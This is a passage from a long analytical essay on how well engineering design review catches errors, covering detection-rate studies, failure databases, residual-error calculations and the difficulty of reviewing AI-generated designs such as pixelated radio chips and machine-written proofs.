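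This estimate assumes that the reviewers' successes are independent. If both tend to find the easy errors, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If both miss exactly the same errors, their lists will be identical and the estimate of remaining errors will be zero. Planting errors avoids this problem, but it measures only how well reviewers find errors like the planted ones.

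Research on software also supports having a second person check the work. Savoie and Frey cite consistent evidence that programmers who work in pairs write better code, with the largest benefit on complex tasks. They also cite an estimate that commercial programs used to simulate physical systems contain 8 to 12 serious faults per thousand lines, even though companies presumably test them before sale.

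### The available rates

The table below gives the figures for different kinds of check. Two rows come from computer simulations of the design of a concrete beam, one by Stewart and the other by de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*. The results of both simulations depend on the rules the researchers chose for when a simulated engineer notices an odd result.

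| Type of check | Share found or corrected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model, one change at a time | 52% of engineers found the error | Moderate: a randomised experiment, but only one planted error |
| Using a model, several changes at once | 4% of engineers found the error | Moderate: the same experiment |
| Independent detailed check of calculations | No reliable general rate | Weak: preliminary surveys of practising engineers |
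| Overview check | No reliable general rate | Weak: preliminary surveys of practising engineers |
| All checks before construction | 84% of remembered errors | Weak: leaves out errors nobody found |
| Self-check | 32% or 49% of flawed designs corrected | Very weak: two simulations |
| Supervisor's check after a self-check | 27% of the remaining flawed designs corrected | Very weak: one simulation |

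The percentages measure different things, so an owner can't combine them to estimate what several checks would achieve together. The experimental figures are also uncertain because each group had only 27 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 69 percent for one change at a time, and from 1 to 18 percent for several. These ranges account only for chance in choosing the engineers, and the rate could be very different for another kind of error.

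The experiments hardly test omissions. Stewart's simulation assumes that the designer never leaves out a step. In the catapult experiment, the faulty input was one of the seven that every participant varied, so everyone had reason to think about it. An engineer can't vary a load that is missing from the model, like the forgotten water tank on the viewing platform. Savoie and Frey count such omissions as mistakes and argue that mistakes, so defined, must be common in engineering models.

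A researcher could test how often reviewers notice omissions by giving them an otherwise correct calculation with one load left out and recording how many ask about it. Wrong assumptions are harder to plant, because the researcher must first know that they are wrong. In 1938, a researcher who accepted the deflection theory would have marked the Tacoma reviewers' answer as correct.

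## How many approved designs are still unsafe

The number of approved designs that are still unsafe depends on both the reviewers' detection rate and how many designs were unsafe before the review. If reviewers find 90 percent of serious errors, they will approve far fewer unsafe designs when 1 design in 100 starts out with a serious error than when 1 in 5 does. An owner therefore needs to know the residual error rate, which is the share of designs that still contain a serious error after all checks.

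Nobody seems to have measured what share of approved designs for ordinary buildings are unsafe. Researchers have counted collapses, deaths, insurance claims and reported mistakes, and engineers in Munich once inspected every building of a certain kind that the city owned. These findings set rough limits on the share.

### Why famous collapses give no base rate

A base rate is how often something happens in a whole population. To calculate one from the Hyatt Regency or the I-35W bridge, someone would have to divide the number of failures by the number of similar designs that reviewers approved in the same period. A rough calculation is possible for Sleipner A, since Norwegian Contractors had already built eleven platforms of the same type, which makes the rate one loss in twelve. But that rate is a poor estimate for other platforms, because people only calculate it for companies that have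 lost one.

A list of famous collapses also omits the errors that reviewers caught, which makes review look worse than it is. Structures look safer than they are because the list omits flawed ones that are still standing. The I-35W bridge would have been counted as sound for about forty years before it collapsed.

The way researchers collect cases can greatly change the result. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) covers 275 errors reported by North American engineers and government agencies. About three-quarters were discovered because the structure collapsed, cracked, leaked or moved. In Hanson's interviews, by contrast, engineers had caught 84 percent of the errors before construction. The two groups may have worked equally well, since Fraczek's respondents probably thought of damaged buildings when asked about errors, while Hanson's thought of their own daily checking.

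The same thing happens within one country. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) compares three Dutch failure databases covering roughly the same years.

| | Trade newspaper | Arbitration awards | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 151 | 189 |
| Typical outcome | 51% partial or total collapse | 27% partial or total collapse | 84% no damage |
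| Main cause arose during design | 15% | 26% | 61% |

Design is either a minor cause of structural problems or the main one, depending on the collection of cases. Each source skews its collection. Newspapers report collapses, owners go to arbitration over damage, and nearly 70 percent of the confidential reports came from building officials, who spend much of their time looking at drawings. Terwel and colleagues average the design shares from the three collections to about 35 percent, but averaging skewed samples doesn't make them representative.

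The collections are also small, with only 741 cases from more than twenty years. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands. At that rate, the collections hold about one mistake in 500, although many of the others would never have led to a failure.

### Eight hundred failures

The best-known collection of failures is by Matousek and Schneider, who examined 800 cases in the 1970s, many of them from insurers. *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results. The word "failure" is misleading here, because only 384 of the cases concerned load-bearing structures, and about 110 of those ended in collapse. In about half of all the cases, the damage cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs.

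Matousek and Schneider asked whether anyone had considered the influence that started the damage, such as a load or a soil condition. In 26 percent of cases nobody had. In another 26 percent someone had considered it incorrectly, and in 16 percent insufficiently. In these 68 percent of cases, a second person could, in principle, have asked a useful question. In 22 percent, people had recognised the danger and accepted it, so a reviewer who pointed it out would have added nothing new. The remaining 10 percent are unknown.

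According to Terwel and colleagues, Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective control could have prevented many of the failures. The 68 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share that another check of the design might have caught. It includes errors made on site, as well as errors that a reviewer would have found only by thinking of an influence that everyone else had missed, which looks easier in hindsight. The errors in a collection of failures also got past whatever checks took place, so they are probably harder to find than the average error.

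Of 295 cases with errors in planning and design, errors in the basic concept accounted for 34 percent, errors in the structural analysis for another 34 percent, and errors in drawings and specifications for 19 percent. A reviewer who only repeats the calculations would therefore be checking the part of the design that contained the error in about a third of these cases.

### Collapses and deaths per year

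Collapses can be expressed as a rate across all buildings. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that a building has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in a given year. In *Structural Safety in the Netherlands*, Horikx (2020) puts the actual probability of failure there below 1 in a million over recent decades, while the codes require about 1 in 100,000.

Deaths are even rarer. *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland* (Duckenfield, 2016) reproduces a 1999 comparison of risks that puts deaths from building collapse at 0.002 per 100 million hours of exposure, compared with 15 for car travel. At that rate, someone who was always indoors would have about a 1 in 6 million chance of dying in a collapse each year. British statistics from the early 1970s are of the same order of magnitude, with an average of six deaths a year in completed structures.

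Buildings are much more dangerous during construction. The same British figures include eight deaths a year in buildings under construction, among far fewer people. In the Netherlands, Terwel counted about four deaths a year from structural failure among 493,000 building workers, or 8 per million. A design review that covers only the finished structure, as at Florida International University, leaves out the period when people nearby are most at risk.

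Many collapses kill nobody, as at Hartford and Eindhoven, so death counts understate how often structures fail. A single disaster can also greatly change the average number of deaths per year. The Dutch newspaper collection includes 43 deaths over 17 years, or 2.5 a year. One collapse as deadly as the Hyatt Regency's would have raised that to about 9.

Even a perfect count of collapses would not give the share of unsafe designs, because

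collapses from error = number of buildings × share with a serious error × yearly chance that such a building collapses.

Suppose an imaginary country has a million buildings, ten of which collapse each year, nine because of errors. If 1 percent of the buildings contain a serious error, each flawed building has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of collapsing in a year. If 10 percent do, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. Both combinations produce about nine collapses a year, so nobody could tell from the collapse record which is correct.

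Most flawed buildings probably stay up. Terwel (2014), in *Structural Safety*, noted that human error caused about 90 percent of failures in the Dutch figures and that the European code leaves out human error when calculating the probability of failure, yet the number of residents killed stayed within accepted limits. Terwel explains that real structures are often stronger than engineers calculate, because when one part is overloaded, others can take over some of its load. Many also sag or crack before they fall, which gives people time to leave.

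Some structures, such as the Miami footbridge, have very little of this reserve. Terwel also notes that no rare disaster with many victims happened during the years studied.

### What "human error causes 60 to 90 percent of failures" means

Engineers often cite a figure in this range to argue for more checking. The argument may be right, but the figure is weak support for it because it is a share of failures. It does not show how many designs contain errors or how often an error leads to failure. In the imaginary country, human error causes 90 percent of collapses. If a tenth of its buildings contain a serious error, 99,991 of those 100,000 buildings still do not collapse that year.

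A high percentage also does not mean that engineers are careless, because human error's share of failures rises when safety factors prevent more of the failures caused by chance variations. The percentage also falls slowly as reviewers prevent more errors. If reviewers in the imaginary country prevented half of the nine collapses from error, human error would still account for 4.5 out of 5.5, or 82 percent.

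The share of failures attributed to human error also depends on how the term is defined. In a survey summarised by Frühwald and colleagues, Walker attributes 90 percent of failures to causes that larger safety factors could not have prevented, and labels them gross human errors. But 7 of those 90 percentage points come from a category that includes sabotage, natural catastrophe and unforeseeable misuse, and another 5 from "others". Love (2011) credits Matousek and Schneider with finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 percent of failures. Their breakdown of influences reaches even 80 percent only if some of the risks that people knowingly accepted are counted as errors.

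Human error includes mistakes on site and in use, which is the most important point for an owner who is paying for design review. In the nine surveys that Frühwald and colleagues tabulate, the share of errors from planning and design ranges from 19 to 55 percent. They warn that such statistics are always incomplete and biased, since the people involved often have a strong interest in hiding what happened. They also warn that the surveys classify errors differently.

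### Inspecting buildings that have not failed

A better way to find flawed buildings is to inspect every building in a chosen group, including those nobody has complained about. Inspections that follow a collapse usually look for one known fault, as in the Dutch search for floors like those at Eindhoven, but Munich's inspections were broader.

In January 2006 the timber roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed and killed several people. Frühwald and colleagues list unsuitable glue, leaking water and errors in the structural calculations among the causes. More than 50 other roofs failed in central Europe that winter. Dietsch, Wolfrum and Winter, in *Evaluation of wide-span timber structures*, found that snow had exceeded the design load in only 13 percent of the cases they could classify, although many people blamed it for the failures.

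Munich then asked Dietsch and colleagues, together with five checking engineers, to assess all 152 of its wide-span timber structures. They started with 45 that had riskier structural systems or that, like sports and assembly halls, would endanger more people if they failed.

| Group | Inspected | Closed at once | Repair needed before winter | Total with structural failings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
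| Highest priority | 45 | 2 | 19 | 47% |
| All others | 107 | 0 | 15 | 14% |
| All | 152 | 2 | 34 | 24% |

In both buildings the city had to close, the bracing meant to keep the roof from moving sideways was inadequate or missing. In the others, most faults were in the calculations or construction of bracing, joints and large glued beams. For roofs that could not be repaired in time, the city measured the snow on selected reference roofs and planned to close a building once the snow reached 80 percent of what its roof could safely carry.

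This is the most useful figure available because it counts sound buildings as well as flawed ones. But the 24 percent that needed urgent work includes cases of bad workmanship as well as design errors, and some of the structures may have deteriorated or changed use since they were approved, so the figure does not show how often design review misses errors. For many buildings the drawings and calculations had disappeared, so the engineers had to measure the members and calculate again. Wide-span timber roofs are also more demanding than ordinary floors and walls. On the other hand, these were public buildings in a state with strict rules on checking, and they were in use before the inspection, with nothing to make a visitor suspect a problem.

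### Near misses

Confidential reporting schemes collect errors that people found before anyone was hurt. In Britain, engineers can write to CROSS, which professional institutions and the safety regulator support. According to Duckenfield, CROSS has no standard form, publishes short anonymous accounts in a quarterly newsletter, and tries not to assign blame. A Dutch scheme, which began in 2007, let anyone in the industry report a mistake through a website.

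In 61 percent of the Dutch reports, the main cause arose during design, but people discovered only 27 percent of the mistakes during design. Even if all the mistakes discovered during design were design errors, that leaves 34 of the 61 percentage points, so more than half of the reported design errors were found only after construction had started or finished. The proportion for all design errors is probably much lower, because few people would report a mistake that a colleague corrected the same afternoon.

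Other near misses never reach a reporting scheme. Duckenfield, a structural engineer with over forty years' experience, presents 32 Irish failures and near misses drawn from his own cases and interviews with senior colleagues. Nobody had published their technical details before. Contractors had caused about 60 percent of them and designers about 40 percent, but the three that could have killed the most people were all designer errors. They involved a large curved bridge, a precast staircase in a school, and a building whose concrete piles stood in chemically contaminated ground. Duckenfield chose the cases partly because they were instructive, so the percentages can't be generalized to Irish construction. The cases do suggest that counting errors without weighing their consequences could understate the importance of design.

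Reports of this kind continue to appear. Chevin (2025), in *Hidden defects are testing faith in Britain’s buildings*, cites recent defects and near misses to argue that the industry needs stronger oversight and better checks of competence. That may well be true. But when reports increase, it is hard to know whether buildings have become worse or people have become more willing to report problems. When a firm submits no reports, the people running a reporting scheme can't tell whether the firm is careful or is not reporting its problems.

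### Two simulations

Nobody can build thousands of flawed structures to see which ones fall, so some researchers have simulated the process from the designer's error to the structure's failure.

Stewart and Melchers modeled the design of a rafter in a steel portal frame, the kind of frame that holds up many warehouses. In their model, checks worked best at efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. If efficiency means the share of errors found and the checks are independent, two checks at 0.9 leave 1 percent of the errors, but two at 0.6 leave 16 percent. With 16 percent left, failures could nearly disappear only if most of those errors were harmless, which is plausible for slips in a simple calculation.

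In the concrete beam simulation by de Haan and colleagues, each step, such as looking up a rule or calculating a value, had a certain chance of going wrong, and the program drew the size of the error at random. When a simulated engineer checked the result, the program compared it with a range an engineer would find realistic. If the result fell outside that range, the engineer tried again, but after two attempts the design went ahead with the wrong value. Without any check, 78 percent of designs had no error in the amount of steel in the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85 percent, and a superior's check raised it to 89 percent.

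Errors still remain in 11 percent of the designs, but the superior improved safety far more than the rise from 85 to 89 percent suggests.

| Designer and checks | Probability of failure, beam in a frame | Probability of failure, single beam |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, self-check only | 0.11% | 0.52% |
| Experienced, self-check and superior | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Inexperienced, self-check only | 0.13% | 0.54% |
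| Inexperienced, self-check and superior | 0.04% | 0.11% |

The superior's check cut the number of flawed designs by about a quarter but the probability of failure by 70 to 80 percent, because it removed almost all the designs with far too little steel, which are the dangerous ones. It did so because de Haan and colleagues built the model's check to notice large errors more often than small ones. Real checkers may also do this.

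Experience made little difference, probably because the beam was so simple. Using a frame instead of a single beam helped considerably, since a frame has other ways to carry the load when one section is weak.

De Haan and colleagues warn against taking the failure probabilities literally. They call the underlying error rates quite subjective and say the results are useful only for comparing one design process with another. They took the rates from a method for people who operate machinery and adjusted them by half to suit design work. A quick calculation supports the warning. If each beam had a 0.1 percent chance of failing and a building had 100 separately designed beams, about one building in ten would have a beam that failed, which is far more than happens in practice.

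Better data on error rates would help, but the construction industry doesn't collect it. For *Measuring the impacts of human and organizational factors on human errors*, Ren, Nane and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 14 experts in Dutch construction to estimate how likely people are to make errors under various conditions. They included ten questions whose answers they already knew, to judge how much weight to give each expert. The method is careful, but the results are still opinions, and they don't cover how often reviewers miss errors.

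### What a second reviewer adds

With no measured residual error rate, the best an owner can do is to work out how it would depend on the number of reviewers. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that 10 percent of designs contain one serious error each, that every reviewer finds 70 percent of such errors, and that the designer corrects whatever they find without adding new ones. If the reviewers succeed and fail independently,

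residual error rate = share flawed at the start × (1 − detection rate)ⁿ,

where n is the number of reviewers. One reviewer leaves 3 percent of designs flawed, and two leave

10% × 0.3² = 0.9%.

If each further reviewer removed 70 percent of what was left, enough reviewers could make the rate as low as the owner wants, but engineers have long doubted that reviews are independent in this way. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, a 1985 paper that treats checking as a series of trials, like tosses of a weighted coin, describes the usual independence assumptions as restrictive.

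Now suppose that 20 percent of the serious errors are shared errors, which none of the reviewers can see. Each reviewer finds 87.5 percent of the other errors. Everyone's detection rate is still 70 percent, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the formula becomes

residual error rate = share flawed at the start × [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.875)ⁿ],

and two reviewers leave

10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²) = 2.1%.

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 designs, of which 100 start out flawed.

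| Number of reviewers | Flawed designs left, independent reviewers | Flawed designs left, 20% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 20.0 |

If 10 percent of designs start out flawed and every reviewer misses the same 20 percent of errors, at least 2 percent of designs will remain flawed no matter how many reviewers check them. The third reviewer costs as much as the first and finds about one error in 1,000 designs.

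An owner could easily misread the results. The two situations look identical after the first review. In the second review, independent reviewers find 21 more errors and leave 9 flawed designs undetected, while reviewers who share the designer's assumptions find about 9 and leave 21. The first result might alarm the owner and the second might seem reassuring, even though it leaves more flawed designs. A second review that finds little may mean that the design is good, or that both reviewers are checking for the same problems.

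More reviewers can lower this floor if the difficult errors are hard to find rather than impossible. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding a difficult error and an 85 percent chance of finding any other, so that each still finds 70 percent of errors overall. Two reviewers then leave 1.8 percent of designs flawed, and ten leave 0.7 percent. But few owners would pay for ten reviews, and two reviewers would do nearly as well as these ten if they missed errors independently of each other.

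Suppose instead that reviewers cannot see 20 percent of the errors, and that after two reviews the owner orders a different kind of check, such as a physical test, which finds only half of the remaining errors, whether or not reviewers could see them. This check would reduce the flawed designs from about 21 to 11, even though its detection rate is poor compared with the reviewers'. A third reviewer with a detection rate of 70 percent would leave 20.

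## Reviewing a design whose working nobody can explain

A trained engineer could have understood any of the designs described so far, even where nobody did in time. Computer programs now produce some designs that work, but the people who ordered them can't explain how. None of the inquiries above dealt with a structure like that, so the clearest examples come from electronics.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

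A phone's radio chip contains transistors, which amplify signals, and metal patterns called passives, which carry signals between other parts and filter out unwanted frequencies. Engineers usually assemble passives from textbook shapes such as coils and lines, each with a known function. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, calls the work a "dark art" that takes years to master.

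Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts instead by specifying what the passive component should do. A program divides the available area into a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, and rearranges them until the layout meets the specification in a simulation of the electric and magnetic fields. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ layouts, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷. The group's 2024 paper in Nature Communications describes a version that uses deep learning. Sengupta said of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

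Sengupta now leads a $10 million effort by government and industry to automate the design of wireless chips, announced in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). At the University of Southern California, researcher Chenna uses guided random search, which needs no earlier designs to learn from. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that the search arranges several layers of metal, where the early Princeton work used one, and that this makes the chips smaller and better. In physics, an AI model found an improved design for gravitational-wave detectors, and nobody understands why it works, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*.

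These designs obey the laws of physics, so an engineer can calculate what a given layout will do, but can't say which part does which job and therefore can't easily predict what will happen if a part changes. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that engineers have hardly studied how pixelated passives work and have no established method for finding the fault when one misses its target.

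An explanation may still exist. Zhou and Sengupta cite measurements of one filter in which the currents flowed much as they do in conventional components. They also gave 22 layouts, written as text, to the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, without any calculation software. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 and described each layout as a circuit of familiar parts. On the eight layouts from an automated search, it placed features about 16 percent too low in frequency and identified the intended frequency of only three. It then improved seven failing designs and brought five within specification. In one of them, it found a block of metal connected only to ground, proposed changing two tiles to connect the block to the signal path, and predicted a loss of 0.42 decibels. In simulation, the change reduced the loss from 0.799 to 0.456 decibels.

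Zhou and Sengupta did not compare these repairs with a blind search of equal effort, so the repairs alone don't prove that the explanations were right. The accurate prediction is better evidence. Even a rough explanation could help a reviewer, since an expected value that was off by 16 percent would still have exposed the error of nearly 50 percent in Sleipner's shear force.

### What a reviewer could still do

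Suppose the market hall with the hanging platform gets a new roof of 3,000 steel bars. A program placed the bars to carry a list of loads with as little steel as possible, and nobody can say why any particular bar is where it is. The reviewer can still do part of the usual work.

| Step | Does it need an explanation of the design? | What the reviewer can do with this roof |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the load path | Yes | Read off the force in each bar, without knowing what the bar is for |
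| List the hazards | Partly | List snow, wind and crowds as for any roof, but not the weaknesses peculiar to this one |
| Expect an answer | Mostly | Predict the total force on the columns, but not the force in one bar |
| Read a warning sign | Yes | See that a bar has bowed, without knowing whether it matters |
| Recompute the forces | No | Build a second model in different software |
| Test | Only to choose the test | Load a joint or a scale model until it breaks |
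| Check stated limits | No | Compare every bar with the code |

A reviewer can partly predict the answer because forces must balance in any structure. The bars that cross an imaginary cut through the roof must together balance the load on one side of it. If only one bar crosses the cut, the reviewer can work out the force in it, but if forty do, the reviewer can work out only their combined effect and needs to know how stiff each bar is to say how they share it. The hand check on Sleipner was easy because the wall had one support at each end and the water pushed on it evenly.

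Computing power can replace some of the understanding needed to list hazards. An engineer who knows that one bar keeps another from bowing will ask what happens if a plumber cuts the first one to fit a pipe. In the unexplained roof, any of the 3,000 bars might have that role, so a reviewer can have a computer remove each in turn and recalculate. But checking every pair takes about 4.5 million runs, and every group of three about 4.5 billion. The computer also tests only the kinds of damage someone has specified, so it would miss a fire under one corner or a column sinking into wet soil unless a person had thought of those hazards.

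It is harder to find a substitute for understanding when judging warning signs. The designers at Hartford and Miami knew what each part of their structure was for, but they still explained away the sag at Hartford and the cracks at Miami. With the unexplained roof, nobody would have a basis for saying whether a bowed bar was harmless or dangerous. The best substitute is a rule that the owner sets beforehand, such as closing the building if any bar is more than a certain distance out of line. The owner could follow this rule without an explanation of the roof, but might need one to choose a sensible distance.

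### Sorting the missed hazards

The same distinction can be applied to the flaws that reviewers actually missed.

| Structure | What reviewers missed | Could a check that needs no explanation have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| I-35W bridge | Gusset plates half as thick as they should be | Yes, by routine calculation or with a ruler |
| Quebec Bridge | An outdated estimate of the weight | Yes, by adding up the weight again |
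| Miami footbridge | The sliding force on a joint | Yes, by recalculating every joint at every stage |
| Sleipner A | Too little shear force at the ends of a wall | Partly. A finer mesh would have changed the force, but the code formula could still have passed the wall |
| Citicorp Center | Too much gravity subtracted at the joints | Partly. A rule existed, but someone had to decide that it covered the braces |
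| Hyatt walkways | The lower walkway's weight on the upper connection | Partly. A load test would have shown the weakness, if someone had picked that connection |
| Hartford roof | Bars free to bow sideways | Partly. A limit on the sag would have stopped the work without showing the cause |
| Eindhoven car park | Weak seams between planks | Partly. A load test would have worked, if it had included a seam in the right place |
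| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Twisting in a moderate wind | Only in a wind tunnel, and nobody thought the design needed that test |

These entries are judgements, and hindsight makes the last column look easier than it was. Even so, they suggest that a lack of understanding does not fully explain the disasters. In three of the nine cases, a clerk could have found the flaw by patiently checking the drawings against the code. In most of the others a mechanical check existed, but someone had to choose it from many possible checks, and engineers make that choice by thinking about how the structure works.

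### From designs people understand to designs they don't

Reviewers missed serious hazards in structures that they could understand. Several steps of a review depend on that understanding, and a design that nobody can explain weakens or removes them. This is the argument for expecting reviewers to miss a larger share of the hazards in such a design, unless something else improves enough to make up for the loss.

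The disasters support only the first of these statements. They show that ordinary review has little redundancy, so a reviewer who loses some of its steps can't count on the others to catch everything. The claim that some steps depend on understanding comes from examining the steps themselves. The assumption that nothing else improves is the weakest, because several things might. A program doesn't get tired or misplace a decimal point. Reviewers might also be more careful with a design they know they can't follow. Duncan approved the Hyatt rods because he thought he understood them, and Goldstein thought it obvious that diagonal winds did not matter at the Citicorp Center, but nobody could be that sure about 3,000 unexplained bars.

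Automated search tends to pick layouts that the simulation overrates, because every simulation is slightly wrong and the program picks the layout with the highest rating. Human designers have this problem to a much smaller degree because they compare fewer layouts. If 1,000 candidate roofs can all carry the same load, and the simulation's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the highest-rated roof will on average seem about 16 percent stronger than it is. An engineer who uses the same simulation to pick the best of three such roofs will overestimate its strength by only about 4 percent on average.

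A reviewer who reruns the winning layout in the same software will get the same overly favorable result. Software with different errors would remove most of the overestimate, so recomputing in different software is more useful for a design that came from a search than for one that an engineer drew. It would not help if both programs left out the same thing, such as the flexibility of the braces at Hartford.

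### Reviewers who never looked

One objection is that these disasters are weak evidence about whether reviewers need to understand a design, because so many of the reviewers did not look. The Hyatt's engineers said they had checked the walkways when they had not. The reviewer in Miami did not check the joints. Investigators found no calculations for the main gusset plates of the Minneapolis bridge. These reviews would have failed even on a simple design, and the remedy is a proper fee, a clear scope and someone who asks to see the calculations. A careful review of a roof whose design nobody can explain might well find more faults than a careless review of a simple roof.

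This is largely right, so nobody can use the famous failures to measure how hard a hazard is to find. But it doesn't apply to all of them. On Sleipner A, outside consultants examined every skewed element and still left the tricells unchanged. Tacoma's reviewers admitted they had not checked the stresses, but they did consider the narrow deck and approved it because of a theory they believed.

The low fees and short deadlines that made the other reviewers careless would also remain, whoever or whatever produced the design. A thorough review of the unexplained roof would cost more than usual, because it would require thousands of calculations and some physical tests instead of a few well-chosen checks. A firm that had cut its price by 45 percent to win the job would be even less likely to do all that work.

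Understanding a design also lets people outside the formal review notice problems. A technician saw that one rod had become two, a professor thought the Citicorp columns were in the wrong place, and a Hartford citizen worried about the sag. Only the warning about the Citicorp Center led to a repair, and that alarm may have been false. But a list of famous failures would leave out any question that led a designer to correct a drawing in time. Outsiders would ask fewer such questions about a roof in which every bar looks equally strange.

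### Structures that stay up

Another objection is that if reviewers miss so much and buildings still stand, perhaps it doesn't matter much that they would miss somewhat more. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that a building has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing in a given year.

Review is only one reason for the low rate. Engineers have built most kinds of structure many times and changed the codes after failures. They also leave spare strength without meaning to, for instance when they use one beam size throughout a floor because it is simpler to order.

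A program told to save steel will remove any material that isn't needed to carry the listed loads, including material that would have helped against an unlisted load. Human designers did something similar when they stopped using deep trusses in suspension bridges. The trusses weren't needed to carry traffic, but they also resisted twisting, which nobody had listed among their functions. The Tacoma bridge was built without that protection. An owner can guard against this by requiring spare strength in the instructions, for example by specifying that the roof must survive the loss of any one bar. This restores some of the reserve but gives up some of the savings.

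Experience with ordinary buildings also can't vouch for a new kind. If a type of structure really had a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse each year, people would need to see about 300,000 building-years without a collapse to be 95 percent confident that the chance was no higher:

(1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A thousand roofs whose designs nobody can explain would take 300 years to provide that. The figure would still assume that the roofs fail independently, but roofs designed by the same program may share a flaw, as the floors at Eindhoven and elsewhere did.

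### Tests in place of explanations

A reviewer may not need to know why a design works if tests can establish that it does. Makers of radio chips can build a chip and measure it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and patients had good reason to take it because it had worked for so many others.

For chips this is mostly convincing. A factory makes many copies, and a bad one costs little. The specification gives a range of frequencies, so a laboratory can test the whole range in an afternoon. The passive components in Zhou and Sengupta's repair tests had to meet limits over a band only 2 to 6 gigahertz wide.

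A building is usually the only one of its kind, and its owner can't load it until it breaks. No laboratory can subject it to a fifty-year storm or forty winters of rust. Engineers can break copies of a single joint, as the National Bureau of Standards did after the Hyatt collapse, and it would be sensible to do this for every type of joint in the unexplained roof. But such a test covers only the conditions that someone chose to test. A test of the finished span in Miami, for example, would have missed the danger during construction.

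People who design with these tools don't usually claim that tests or simulations are enough where lives are at stake. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which presents a program for laying out circuit boards, warns that its simulated results are not sufficient validation for safety-critical use and calls for both specialist review and physical tests. The paper treats testing as an addition to review, though a routine caution in an ethics statement is weak evidence about practice.

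Testing an opaque design helps more than adding another reviewer, because testing doesn't depend on an explanation of how the design works. How well it can replace an explanation depends on how many copies are built, how much damage a failure would do, and whether a laboratory can reproduce the conditions of use. These factors all favor testing for chips, but they severely limit what it can do for bridges and tall buildings.

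### A higher floor

The formula for flawed designs that remain after review gives a rough idea of what is at stake. In the earlier example, 10 percent of designs started out with a serious error and reviewers could not see 20 percent of those errors, so at least 2 percent of designs stayed flawed. Suppose that with unexplained designs reviewers can't see half of the errors, and that each reviewer still finds 87.5 percent of the others. Two reviewers then leave

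10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125²) = 5.1%.

| Number of reviewers | Flawed designs left per 1,000, 20% of errors invisible | Flawed designs left per 1,000, 50% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 50.1 |
| Any number | at least 20 | at least 50 |

The floor rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. The second reviewer finds about 5 errors in 1,000 designs instead of about 9, which could again mislead an owner into thinking the unexplained designs were safer.

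The 50 percent is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for any kind of structure. The share of machine-made designs that start out with a serious error is just as uncertain. If it were 4 percent instead of 10, the floor would be 2 percent, the same as for designs that people understand. So if these invisible shares were right, a program would have to make fewer than two-fifths as many serious errors as human designers before its designs had a lower floor. With a starting share anywhere from 2 to 20 percent and an invisible share anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the floor could be anywhere from 0.4 to 16 percent.

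An owner therefore can't use the formula to work out how dangerous an unexplained roof is. The formula does strengthen the case for a different kind of check. After two reviews, a physical test that found half of the remaining errors would remove about 25 flawed designs in 1,000, compared with about 11 in the earlier example.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematicians have recently had to deal with results they can trust but cannot follow. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The system's 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, according to Landymore's *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the* (2026). The proof fills 166 dense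 pages. Mathematicians accept it but have learned very little from it so far, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, said the paper "is not written for humans".

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) says this deserved more attention than it got. In a Lean proof, the definitions, the claim and every step are lines of code. A fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A person who trusts the program needs to read only the definitions and the claim, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

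Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Navier-Stokes result seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The proof is correct, but people can still disagree about whether it answers the question they cared about, and the checking program can't settle that.

An engineer could likewise try to prove a claim about the market hall. The claim might be that no bar carries more than its capacity under any combination of the listed loads, provided the steel has the stated strength. This would improve on ordinary review, in which engineers test a limited number of cases, because a proof could cover every wind direction and every depth of snow up to a limit. For the I-35W bridge, the attempt would have failed at the gusset plates, because a proof has to cover every part that the claim mentions.

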